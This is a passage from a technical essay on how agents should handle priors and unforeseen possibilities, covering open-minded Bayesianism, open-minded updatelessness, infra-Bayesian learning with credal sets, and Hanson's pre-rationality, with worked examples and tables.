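In the simplest version, the agent can give each new hypothesis any probability and scales down the rest. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the agent already considers that hypothesis. Every so often, someone suggests a new hypothesis under which the next flip is certain to be tails, and the agent gives it 0.2. Each time, the agent's probability for tails is at least 0.2, so that probability never settles at 0.1.

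Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that a fixed reserve doesn't prevent this, even though later hypotheses must get ever smaller shares of it. A hypothesis that someone writes after seeing the data can fit the data perfectly. After thirty flips of a fair coin, the true hypothesis gives the observed sequence a probability of about one in a billion, while a hypothesis made to fit gives it probability one. Even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis becomes at least a thousand times as probable as the true one. If it then predicts heads with probability 0.9, the agent does too.

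The new hypothesis may soon do badly, but by then someone can suggest another that fits all the flips so far. The wait before each new hypothesis has to be only slightly longer than the previous wait, to make up for its smaller prior. The agent's predictions therefore keep going wrong forever, although the true hypothesis keeps its share of the prior. The philosopher John Earman had worried about the reverse, that later theories would start with too little probability to stand a chance.

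Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this by treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent itself did. The hypothesis in the example then enters with a probability of one in a million and can gain only from what it predicts afterwards. Together with a fixed reserve, this rule guarantees that once the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent's probabilities for the next outcome converge to the true ones with probability one. They conjecture that the same holds for events further ahead, but have not proved it.

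A drawback of this repair is that old evidence can no longer support a new theory. A theory that explains a long-standing anomaly starts with no more probability than one that doesn't, unless the agent chooses to give it more of the reserve. The proof also covers only hypotheses supplied from outside. It doesn't address when an agent should look for new ones, though as Sterkenburg and de Heide remark, real inquirers mostly do so when the existing ones fit badly.

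### Open-minded updatelessness

A missing possibility is more serious for an updateless agent, because the agent has already committed to a policy that it might not have chosen if it had considered every possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this case in *Open-minded updatelessness*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst risks from advanced AI. They fear that early AI systems will rush to commit before their rivals do, and so will commit before thinking of everything relevant.

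A closed-minded agent ignores new possibilities and keeps to its plan. It may not be able to keep to the plan, since it might discover a rule that forbids the planned act. An open-minded agent that thinks of new possibilities adopts a prior that includes them, the one it now thinks it should have had at the start. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, without conditionalising the prior on what it has seen.

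Their main example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first, but it foresees her policy and chooses its best reply to it. Alice gets 0 if she dares and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if both dare. If her policy is to dare whatever the predictor does, it will swerve, so she commits to daring.

Then the predictor dares. Her prior gave this event probability zero, so she can't conditionalise on it. It now occurs to her that the predictor might be crazy, meaning it dares whatever her policy is. Let c be the probability she now thinks she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start. A policy of daring is worth −10c, because only a crazy predictor dares against it. A policy of swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, because then both kinds of predictor dare. She should therefore swerve if c is above 1/10.

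| c | Policy of daring | Policy of swerving | Open-minded Alice | Alice if she conditionalised the new prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | dares | swerves |
| 0.5 | −5 | −1 | swerves | swerves |

In the first row, open-minded Alice dares even though she can see that she will crash. If she took the predictor's move into account, she would compare −10 with −1 and swerve for any value of c.

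Alice therefore keeps an earlier commitment only if she would also have made it at the start with her new prior. She can't undo her past actions, so she chooses among the policies that agree with them.

Other agents can exploit this. If a normal predictor knows that Alice will settle on c = 0.5 when it dares, it can dare on purpose to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues describe a variant that revises its policy only when this can't lead to exploitation. That Alice keeps daring, but by her new prior the policy is worth −5 when she could have −1. No agent can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its new prior, and Macé and colleagues prefer that it follow the new prior. This makes sense if Alice trusts that prior. But an opponent who chooses which possibilities she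 thinks of, and when, has some control over it, so she may have good reason to distrust it.

An open-minded agent might decide to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues mention three possible reasons: revising takes computation, it might lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent now rejects, and other agents may find a fixed policy easier to predict and so take it more seriously.

### Revising the principles behind the prior

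Alice still needs a way to choose c. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help, because it only preserves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities, and with just one kind of predictor on her original list, any c does that. Macé and colleagues also doubt it as a general rule, because thinking of a new possibility can be evidence about the relative probabilities of the old ones. They favour giving the agent principles that assign a prior to any list of possibilities. The principle of indifference, for example, would set c to 0.5.

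The agent can also revise its prior by changing its mind about the principles. Suppose Alice decides that indifference is a poor guide and thinks instead about how predictors come to exist. If she concludes that evolution and similar processes seldom produce one that prefers a crash, she may lower c to 0.05 and go back to daring, without having thought of a new possibility or learned anything about this predictor. In a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the people who first formulated the idea calls this route "philosophy". It could correct errors that thinking of new possibilities can't, such as giving too much weight to Lizard World when the agent had thought of it from the start.

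Demski's argument for revision is closer to the second route. In the dialogue that ends *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he supposes that designers know exactly what people value, can build an updateless machine, and need only choose its prior. A very broad prior would make the machine sacrifice real people's interests for worlds nobody believes in. The designers could give it their own prior instead, but they don't know precisely what that is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, P1 and P2, and the machine could work out which is correct. If P1 is correct, a machine that gave the two even odds forever might cause a catastrophe by the designers' standards, so they would want it to learn which prior is right and stop giving weight to the other.

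Demski then applies the same reasoning to the designers, who are also still working out which prior to endorse and so shouldn't be updateless about that question either. Earlier in the dialogue, an imaginary critic argues that an agent must trust its own prior, since by its own calculations no other beliefs would serve it better. Demski answers that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs, or her own later ones, are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. The critic suggests that she could treat those beliefs as information and plan a response to each possible version of them. But then her present prior would have to contain every version, which a small agent can't manage if the later beliefs are as large as the present ones.

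A commenter doubts that the P1 and P2 example requires any revision. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would show which is which. An ordinary updateless machine has a good policy from the start. It runs the computation if it has time and opens the envelope the result points to, and otherwise it leaves both alone. The machine makes full use of what it finds out without ever changing its prior.

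Demski accepts this for ordinary hypotheses, but his argument needs nosy neighbours, like those that made the machine produce rainbows for people who valued puppies. In the envelope example, a nosy neighbour would be the hypothesis that the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right one does. The commenter can't see how that makes sense, and Demski replies that broad priors contain a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning. So the example shows only that a machine uncertain about the right prior must revise it when the candidates in that prior assign value to, or depend on, one another's worlds. It is unknown how common such candidates would be.

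Another commenter objects that no agent can tell in general which updates are safe. The prior an agent endorses is itself a fact about the world, and somebody could punish the agent for learning it, just as Omega in effect punishes agents for learning how the coin landed. The commenter would rather study particular human priors and the actual environment than look for a general rule. Demski is willing to assume that nobody punishes this kind of learning, as long as the resulting theory behaves tolerably when somebody does.

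A third objection applies to agents that never revise. A programmer's decision to build a machine that will take some action is evidence mainly about what other humans do, while the same decision made by the machine a thousand years later is evidence about what other powerful machines do. So the programmer may not want the machine to decide by its own version of the rule, even if both are updateless. Demski thinks one can exclude such cases by assuming that the world responds only to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrives at it, but the commenter considers this a large assumption.

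### Where the assumptions go

Revision removes some assumptions, but mostly it moves them into the revision rule. The walker's second prior no longer assumes that the bridge is undamaged, but to produce it she needed a share of the probability for the new state and a reason to keep the old ratios. The open-minded Bayesian needs a reserve and a rule about old evidence, and Alice needs principles for setting c. A full description of what each agent would do with every possible addition to its list would be a function from lists to priors, which contains far more than a single prior does.

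This can still be an improvement. A principle like "treat every kind of opponent alike" is short enough for people to examine before they know what kinds there are, which they can't do with a possibility nobody has thought of. For an agent that only predicts, Sterkenburg and de Heide's theorem also means that a poor choice of share eventually stops affecting its forecasts of the next outcome. Alice doesn't have this protection, because whether she crashes depends on whether she sets c above or below 1/10, and the predictor's actions will change c only if they give her something new to think of or a reason to doubt her principles.

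## Infra-Bayesian agents: sets of priors in place of one

Alice had to choose a probability for a crazy predictor, and every way of choosing it required an assumption. An agent could instead describe what it knows with a set of probability distributions and treat none of them as more likely than the others. Decision theorists call this a credal set if it is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its boundary and every weighted average of its members. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematics of AI alignment, built a theory of learning agents on such sets and named it infra-Bayesianism.

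### Two urns

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates credal sets with Ellsberg's paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People usually value a bet that pays $100 if a ball from the second urn is red less than the same bet on the first urn, and the same holds for black. No single prior explains this. If someone thinks a ball from the second urn is red with probability p, the bets on red and black are worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars to her, so they can't both be worth less than $50, the value of either bet on the first urn.

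Suppose her credal set C contains every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7. The standard rule, called maximin, is to choose the policy whose worst expected utility over the set is highest:

π* = argmax over π of min over P in C of E_P[U(π)]

The bet on red is now worth $30, because the lowest probability of red under any prior in the set is 0.3. The bet on black is also worth $30, while each bet on the first urn is worth $50. If she can choose the colour, she can do better by tossing a fair coin to decide, since she then wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. With a single prior, randomising never beats the best fixed choice.

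The rule looks like a game against an opponent who picks the worst distribution. Kosoy treats this opponent as only a mathematical way to represent aversion to Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that one can't express as a probability.

### A string with no law in its odd places

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains the idea with an infinite string of bits. Suppose the agent knows that every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits follow no known pattern and may not follow one at all.

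A single prior must give a probability to every pattern in the odd places. If it treats the odd bits as independent tosses of a fair coin, which is the obvious choice, the agent is practically certain that between 400 and 600 of the first thousand will be 1. As with the ravens, it also learns nothing about the next odd bit from the earlier ones. An agent with a universal prior would soon learn a simple pattern, but that prior assumes that the odd bits come from some computable process, which may not be true.

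The credal set contains every distribution under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits.

| Ticket | Price | Expected gain, fair-coin prior | Worst expected gain over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next even bit is 0 | $0.90 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Next odd bit is 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | −$0.40 |
| Next odd bit is 0 | $0.40 | $0.10 | −$0.40 |
| Both odd-bit tickets together | $0.80 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

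The agent with the single prior buys every ticket, so it loses 40 cents each time if the seller offers only the second ticket and the odd bits are all 0. The maximin agent buys the first ticket and the two odd-bit tickets as a pair, but won't buy either of those two alone.

Averaging over the set would produce another single prior. In a later interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy adds that a wrong guess about the odd bits can also spoil what the agent learns about the even ones. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses and thinks them equally likely. Under A, the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. Under B, each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. The true sequence has 0 for every even bit and 1 for every odd bit. Each pair of bits has probability 0.5 under A and 0.81 under B, so after ten pairs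 B is about 124 times as probable as A. Because B predicted the odd bits better, the agent now gives the next even bit about a 10% chance of being 1, although every even bit so far has been 0. If A and B had been sets of probability distributions that constrained only the even bits, the odd bits would have favoured neither.

### A prior over sets

In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave others open. The agent gives each set Cᵢ a weight wᵢ and values a policy by the weighted average of its worst cases:

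V(π) = Σ wᵢ × min over P in Cᵢ of E_P[U(π)]

One can also merge the sets into one, by taking a member of each in every possible way and averaging them with the weights.

If the real environment lies anywhere in the agent's set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst case it calculated. An agent with several such sets as hypotheses tries to learn which are true and do at least as well as they guarantee. This guarantee is weaker than Blackwell and Dubins's, since the agent may never learn to predict the odd bits, but it suits an embedded agent better. "The even bits are 0" is short enough to store, and it can be true of a world far too complicated for the agent to compute. The agent still needs a grain of truth, meaning that at least one of its sets must contain the real environment. The set of all distributions always contains it, but gives the agent no guidance on how to act.

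The agent still needs a prior over the sets, and infra-Bayesianism doesn't determine the weights. If they depend on the length of each hypothesis's description, somebody has to choose the language for the descriptions. A set containing a single distribution is convex, so the dogmatic prior that kept AIXI at the left-hand lever is also a legitimate infra-Bayesian prior.

### The constant for branches not taken

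The simplest way to update a credal set is to conditionalise every distribution in it. Kosoy points out that this can make an agent abandon a plan that was best by its own standards.

One example is a variant of Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $90. If not, the agent is told only that the ball isn't yellow, bets on red or black, and wins $90 if the bet is right.

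| Black balls in the urn | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black | Red, after "not yellow" | Black, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 | $60 | $90 | $0 |
| 60 | $30 | $60 | $30 | $60 |
| Worst case | $30 | $60 | $30 | $0 |

Before the draw, planning to bet on black is better, because black and yellow together make up 60 balls whatever the mix. After hearing "not yellow", an agent that has conditionalised every distribution switches to red, because it no longer accounts for the good chance it would have had of winning on yellow if there were no black balls.

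Kosoy and Appel's update keeps a record of that chance. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a scaled distribution λμ and a constant b, with value

λ × E_μ[U] + b

When the agent makes an observation, it removes from μ everything incompatible with that observation but doesn't scale up what remains. It adds the expected utility of the removed branches to b. It then rescales every member of the set by the same rule, which preserves the comparison between them.

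With no black balls, "not yellow" had probability 1/3 and yellow was worth $60 on average. After the update, betting on black is worth 1/3 × $0 + $60 = $60, and betting on red is worth 1/3 × $90 + $60 = $90. With 60 black balls, the constant is zero and the bets are worth $60 and $30. The worst cases are again $60 for black and $30 for red, so the agent keeps to its plan.

If the set has one member, the constant adds the same amount to every option and the rule reduces to conditionalising. With more members, the constant affects which member is the worst. Kosoy acknowledges that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler considered an equivalent rule earlier. The drawback of this consistency is that the constant is an amount of utility, so two agents with the same starting set and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs because they want different things.

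### Predictors

Kosoy claims that infra-Bayesianism gives updateless decision theory a precise form, including its verdict on counterfactual mugging, because the agent keeps to its original policy. The construction is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem, this time with a reliable predictor instead of the weak one discussed earlier. The predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave behind a second box, which holds $1,000.

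Under the agent's hypothesis, the predictor can predict anything, but the agent receives infinite utility if a prediction proves false. No observation conflicts with this hypothesis, because the predictor is never wrong. If the policy is to take one box, an empty box would mean a false prediction and therefore infinite utility, so the worst case is $1 million. If the policy is to take both, the worst case is $1,000, so the agent takes one box. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite reward with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event and has the same effect, because the minimum over an empty set is infinite.

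The method fails if nothing tests the prediction. Suppose the million-dollar box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing a full box. A predictor that wrongly expects the agent to take both leaves the box empty, so the agent never gets the chance to prove it wrong. The worst case is then $1,000 for either policy. Kosoy suggests treating this as a limit on which problems are fair, since we can't expect a theory to succeed when the outcome depends on a choice the agent has no chance of facing. Defenders of updatelessness may find that too convenient, because such choices helped motivate their theory.

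### How fast such an agent can learn

Since 2024, several papers have studied learning with credal sets in repeated decisions. In the simplest case, a bandit problem, the agent chooses one of several options, called arms, each round and sees an outcome. Kosoy gives each arm an unknown credal set, from which an adversary may pick a different distribution every round. In one of her examples, a city resets its traffic lights each day. The expected number of leisure trips from a suburb stays the same, but their split between the beach and the cinema varies with the weather, the films and the lights. The city can learn the expected total and plan for the worst split.

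The agent's regret is how far its total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed by knowing the credal sets and always choosing the arm with the highest worst-case expected reward. Kosoy proved that for a large class of these problems, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so average regret per round falls to about a tenth when the number of rounds increases a hundredfold.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this to general classes of hypotheses and work out which of them allow the average shortfall to shrink as a power of T. Their method forecasts by imitating a prediction market, as logical inductors do. Regret is usually measured against the best policy in hindsight, but for some problems with many steps per round, any learner's regret by that standard grows exponentially with the number of steps. Appel and Kosoy therefore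 measure regret against the worst-case value.

An embedded agent also needs to finish its calculations in a reasonable time, which Appel and Kosoy's method doesn't do. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case in which a learner achieves regret of about √T and runs in polynomial time. In a simpler version of their algorithm, the agent keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible. It plays one arm for a block of rounds and enlarges the region if the average outcome falls outside it. The region starts out small, so the agent overrates arms it hasn't tested and keeps trying them until their results fall short. It may never discover some of the adversary's options, but this does no harm if the adversary never uses them. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so a fast method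 for them probably doesn't exist.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for small problems without lasting states. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in environments with Knightian uncertainty, and that it took one box in Newcomb's problem.

The bandit results assume that each arm's credal set stays the same whatever the agent did before, so no single choice can permanently worsen the agent's options. They also assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, though only as a partial description of the environment.

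### Ignorance inside the universal prior

AIXI may already have a credal set. Some programs in the universal prior stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. A common interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say that treating it as total ignorance about what comes next is equally natural. The corresponding credal set contains every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

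If rewards can be zero but not negative, the worst continuation is to get nothing forever, which is worth the same as death, so maximin gives AIXI's usual values. The two interpretations lead to different choices in an example where action 1 always yields 1, while action 2 has a 1/2 chance each time of yielding 2 and a 1/2 chance that the predictions stop. Each round's reward counts half as much as the last, and values are scaled so that always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if stopping means death. If stopping means only that the agent doesn't know what follows, and it knows that every reward is at least 1, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 in the worst case and is the better choice.

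Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can approximate the maximin values from below under fairly general conditions. This isn't always possible with the death interpretation. They don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to fill in the missing probability instead.

### Putting the agent inside its hypotheses

Like AIXI, the agents described so far receive observations and send actions through a fixed channel. To be a complete hypothesis for such an agent, a law of physics needs bridge rules, which specify how the state of the universe determines what the agent observes and how the agent's actions change that state.

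Kosoy illustrates the problem with a towel thrown over a robot's camera. If the hypotheses are about pixels, "physics is as usual until every pixel goes black, and then a constant of nature changes" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. A simplicity prior therefore gives it serious weight, though covering a camera shouldn't affect the laws of nature. Kosoy and Appel add in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that bridge rules make such agents vulnerable to the simulators in the malign prior argument.

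In their theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe runs. For example, an agent may not know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis, the universe contains a calculator that always displays the program's output. Under another, it contains only a rock, which is the same whatever the output.

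For each case, the bridge transform adds a list of outputs that the physical facts don't distinguish. An output may be on the list only if the hypothesis still allows the same physical state when we substitute that output for the actual one. If the calculator displays 0, we can't substitute 1, because the hypothesis rules out a display of 0 with an output of 1. The list therefore contains only 0, which means that the universe has run the program. With the rock, we can substitute either output, so the list may contain both, and the universe need not have run the program.

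This works only with sets of distributions. Suppose the agent instead had a single distribution that gave each output a probability of 1/2. Substituting 0 everywhere would make it certain that the output is 0, which that distribution doesn't allow, so every program would count as running, even in a universe of rocks.

The agent is also a program, which takes a history of observations and returns an action. It looks for the histories on which a universe runs the agent's source code, and uses them to work out what it should expect to observe there. Nobody has to specify a camera or a keyboard as its boundary with the world. The towel hypothesis now needs a long description, because a covered camera is a complicated arrangement of matter. The agent can also give a theory credit for explaining how the agent came to exist.

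The hypotheses cover the outputs of programs, so they can leave the trillionth digit of pi open without giving each value a probability. The agent can find the digit by running the relevant program on its computer. Someone must still choose which programs to include and how to weight the hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel also haven't proved that the approach makes learning faster.

### The monotonicity problem

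Kosoy and Appel note that their theory puts odd constraints on what an agent can want. The original bridge transform allows any list of outputs to be shorter than it needs to be. Even in the universe with the rock, it includes the possibility that the list contains only the true output and the universe has run the program. The agent can therefore never rule out that the universe runs more programs than the physics requires.

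Suppose one program simulates a happy person, worth +10 if it runs, and another simulates someone suffering, worth −10.

| Program | Worst case if the agent runs it | Worst case if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Happy person | 10 | 0 |
| Suffering person | −10 | −10 |

The agent has a reason to run the first program but no reason to avoid the second, because in the worst case the suffering happens anyway. This is the monotonicity problem. The agent can only act as if nothing that happens has negative value, which conflicts with most people's view that creating someone who suffers is bad.

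Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory. She has said that every solution she knows requires accepting some strange philosophical claim, though the theory remains her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent itself. A newer version of the bridge transform removes the constraint by starting from the longest lists, so that the universe runs no more programs than it has to. This answers the objection mathematically. But a maximin agent still has no reason to prevent a harm if its set always allows that harm to happen whatever the agent does, so someone has to make sure the set does not allow this.

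### Is the worst case too cautious?

The example of the walker and the footbridge shows the drawback of caution. The path is worth taking only if the probability that the bridge is standing is above 2/3, and each farmer's report multiplies the odds that it is standing by nine.

| Starting probability that the bridge stands | After one report | After two reports | When she takes the path |
|---|---|---|---|
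| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.988 | After one report |
| Anything from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.988 | 0.9 to 0.999 | After two reports |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Never |

The last walker has tried to assume nothing, so her set includes a prior that gives probability 1 to the bridge being gone. No number of farmers' reports can change that probability, so she never crosses the river.

Kosoy and Appel's agents have a partial answer, because they can hold narrow hypotheses as well as broad ones. Appel and Kosoy point out that an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis in its class will take advantage of a friendly environment, with an average reward that approaches or exceeds the best guarantee any true hypothesis offers. If the odd bits do follow a simple rule, and that rule is among the hypotheses, the agent can learn to exploit it. This is a good reply for repeated choices, but it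 doesn't help someone who will cross a river only once.

Kosoy and Pathak mention results that derive the maximin rule from natural-looking axioms about preferences, and defenders of the rule can also cite these. But someone who rejects the rule's advice can reject one of the axioms, and believing in credal sets doesn't commit anyone to maximin.

### Is the set itself an assumption?

Choosing a set of priors still requires an assumption. A critic can ask why the second urn's probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.7 and not from 0.2 to 0.8. A single prior needed one number, but the set needs two, and we can't get either from the evidence.

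Sets make assumptions easier to compare. The uniform prior and a lopsided one each make an assumption that the other doesn't, but a set that includes both rules out less than either does. The set of all priors rules out nothing, and it can represent the kind of ignorance that Norton said no probability distribution could. With this set, the probability that the cube's side is below one half can be anything from 0 to 1, and so can the probability that it is below one quarter.

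The critic may answer that the agent has to act, and that when it does, it picks a distribution after all. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, under mild conditions and if the agent may randomise, its maximin policy is also the best policy under some single member of the set. The second walker in the table behaves exactly like someone who began at 0.1. On this view, the agent has a pessimistic prior, with no more evidence for it than for any other.

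But that prior changes with the decision. Someone betting on red from the second urn acts as if red had a probability of 0.3, but when she bets on black, she acts as if red had a probability of 0.7. No single distribution describes both choices, even though her knowledge of the urn is the same in each. I think this shows that a set can represent her knowledge more faithfully than any one prior. It doesn't show that she should value both bets at $30, because that depends on a rule for acting under ignorance, which the contents of the urn don't determine.

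## Judging a prior by how the agent came to have it

An agent's starting prior, or set of priors, has a cause, such as its genes, its training or a programmer's choice. An embedded agent can investigate that cause because it is an event in the same world the agent reasons about. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, a page of LessWrong's wiki, imagines an AI whose drunk programmer set its level of optimism by mashing the number pad. The AI learns to predict the world accurately, but that setting still biases its view of anything it doesn't know. It also knows exactly how it came to have the bias, and has to decide what to do about it.

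### Pre-priors

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) proposes a condition that a prior and its origin should jointly satisfy. Standard models can't represent such a condition because they keep each agent's prior fixed across all possible states. Everyone is then certain who has which prior, and nobody can assign a probability to having had a different one.

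Hanson therefore replaces each state with a pair, consisting of a state of the world and an assignment of priors to agents. A pre-prior is a probability distribution over these pairs. It represents what an agent would believe about the world, and about the process that hands out priors, before finding out which prior it would get. The pre-rationality condition is

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

where qᵢ is agent i's pre-prior, E is any event in the world, and p₁, …, p_N are the priors that the N agents receive. An agent's prior must be what its pre-prior becomes on learning who got which prior. Diaconis and Zabell's theorem guaranteed only that some event in a larger space could produce a given prior, whereas Hanson specifies the event. The condition must hold for every assignment that could have occurred, including those that didn't.

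### A prior chosen by a coin

Suppose a programmer flips a fair coin to decide whether a machine starts out 0.9 or 0.1 sure that the walker's bridge stands. The coin lands heads, so the machine starts at 0.9. The programmer then tells it about the coin, which had nothing to do with the bridge. Here are three pre-priors the machine might have:

| Pre-prior | Bridge stands, given heads | Bridge stands, given tails |
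|---|---|---|
| Coin and bridge unrelated, bridge at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coin and bridge unrelated, bridge at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin and bridge related | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *What pre-rationality requires* | *0.9* | *0.1* |

A pre-prior that treats the coin and the bridge as unrelated must give the same number in the last two columns, so it can't meet the condition. The machine can meet it by believing that the coin was likely to land heads if the bridge stood and tails if it was gone. If the coin was fair, these figures imply that it would have matched the bridge nine times in ten. Learning how the coin landed would be as informative as the farmer's report, which also multiplied the odds by nine.

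That is absurd for an ordinary coin. The alternative is for the machine to have the same prior however the coin lands. Pre-rationality doesn't determine what that prior should be, since 0.5, 0.9 and 0.02 would all satisfy it.

### Why different priors require a dispute

Now suppose the programmer flips a separate coin for each of two machines, A and B, and both are pre-rational. Their pre-priors must then give the bridge these probabilities of standing:

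| Priors assigned | According to A's pre-prior | According to B's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|
| A gets 0.9, B gets 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A gets 0.9, B gets 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A gets 0.1, B gets 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A gets 0.1, B gets 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Once A's prior is fixed, A's column is the same whatever B's prior is. So A must believe that its own coin was correlated with the state of the bridge and that B's coin adds no information. B must believe the reverse. If A gets a prior of 0.9 and B gets 0.1, they disagree about the bridge and also about how the programmer's coins worked. The disagreement about the coins is the origin dispute in Hanson's title.

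Hanson's result needs only one agent who thinks that E would have been just as likely if the two priors had been swapped. For that agent, Hanson's condition makes the two priors agree about E. Hanson doesn't assume that the agents share a pre-prior.

Hanson applies this to two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they attribute the disagreement to their priors, each must think that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where one was more likely, and that the other's prior tracks the truth only to the extent that it varies with his own. Ordinary genetics doesn't support this. Even if optimism is partly inherited, under Mendel's rules siblings have the same chance of getting a gene for it, whether or not optimism is warranted. Hanson thinks the same of beliefs that children copy from adults. Some children may be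 better at extracting information from what they see, but that is a difference in evidence, not in priors. An attitude shared by the whole species may be acceptable, but it can't explain why two people differ.

People start forming beliefs before they learn about genetics, so Hanson also states the condition relative to background knowledge B. The agent's pre-prior, conditioned on both B and the assignment, must then equal its prior conditioned on B.

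Twelve years later, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson explains why this matters for ordinary disagreements. Suppose you expect a friend's future estimate of some number to be higher than yours, and you tell her so. If you share a prior and are both ideal Bayesians, you can't still expect her estimate to be too high after she has heard you, because you expect her to adjust for what you said. People often do expect such disagreements to persist, and they could defend this by citing different priors. Hanson's argument is meant to rule out that defence.

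### Should the machine change its mind?

Demski's *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* recounts Wei Dai's reply, which uses a robot much like the machine above. Dai argues that the condition requires an agent to believe that a rational process created it, a belief that is often false. Hanson denies this and says he only wants agents to consider the information in how they were created. Demski takes him to mean that someone who learns that her genes made her optimistic should adjust towards the species average, and can then treat whatever else shaped her prior as sound.

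A commenter on Dai's account of the argument gives a more troubling example. A lottery allocates kits for building AIs, and a sensible winner builds one that gives every future ticket a 1/1,000 chance. If a superstitious entrant had won instead, she would have built an AI that gave her own next ticket a 1/10 chance. The sensible AI knows this but doesn't think her ticket would have been luckier, so it violates the condition even though it seems to have made no mistake. Hanson agrees that anyone who reasonably believes "a crazy programmer would have given me crazy beliefs" isn't pre-rational as he defined it. He says he mainly wanted to show that people who are not crazy, and who commonly believe this of each other, can't knowingly disagree. This claim is much narrower, because violating the condition no longer shows that the agent's actual prior is bad.

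Dai also asks how an agent that isn't pre-rational could become so. Hanson suggests replacing the prior with the pre-prior conditioned on the assignment. Dai points out that this may leave the prior unchanged. For the machine that got 0.9, the natural pre-prior is the one in the first row of the earlier table, which returns 0.9. A machine that got 0.1 would probably get 0.1 back.

Demski shares Hanson's sense that something is wrong with this machine, even though it breaks no law of probability. When a commenter asks whether averaging arbitrary priors would make anyone more accurate, Demski answers that it lowers the expected squared error by reducing variance without changing the bias. In the bridge example, if the programmer's coin decides between 0.9 and 0.1, the squared error is 0.01 or 0.81, an average of 0.41 whether or not the bridge stands. A machine that always starts at 0.5 has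 a squared error of 0.25.

But the machine judges by its own prior, which gives it no reason to switch. These are the errors expected by the machine that got 0.9:

| | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the assigned prior | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Switch to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The coin has landed heads, so the machine expects that switching to 0.5 would raise its error from 0.09 to 0.25. Dai's tentative solution is a trade between possible worlds, like the one an updateless agent makes with Omega. The two possible machines are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would have done so too. Moving together lowers the average error across both outcomes of the coin, according to the 0.9 machine's own prior. The trade works only if the machine cares about a version of itself that never existed, and Dai wasn't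 sure whether the machine should change its prior or only act as if it had.

A designer could also build the correction in beforehand. In Demski's example, cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's beliefs. The designer can write the robot's probability distribution so that the robot repairs its beliefs when it finds evidence of a hit, provided the damage isn't too great. For this robot, "a ray hit that memory cell" is the background knowledge B. But this works only because the designer has decided which influences count as damage, and Hanson's condition provides no way to make that decision.

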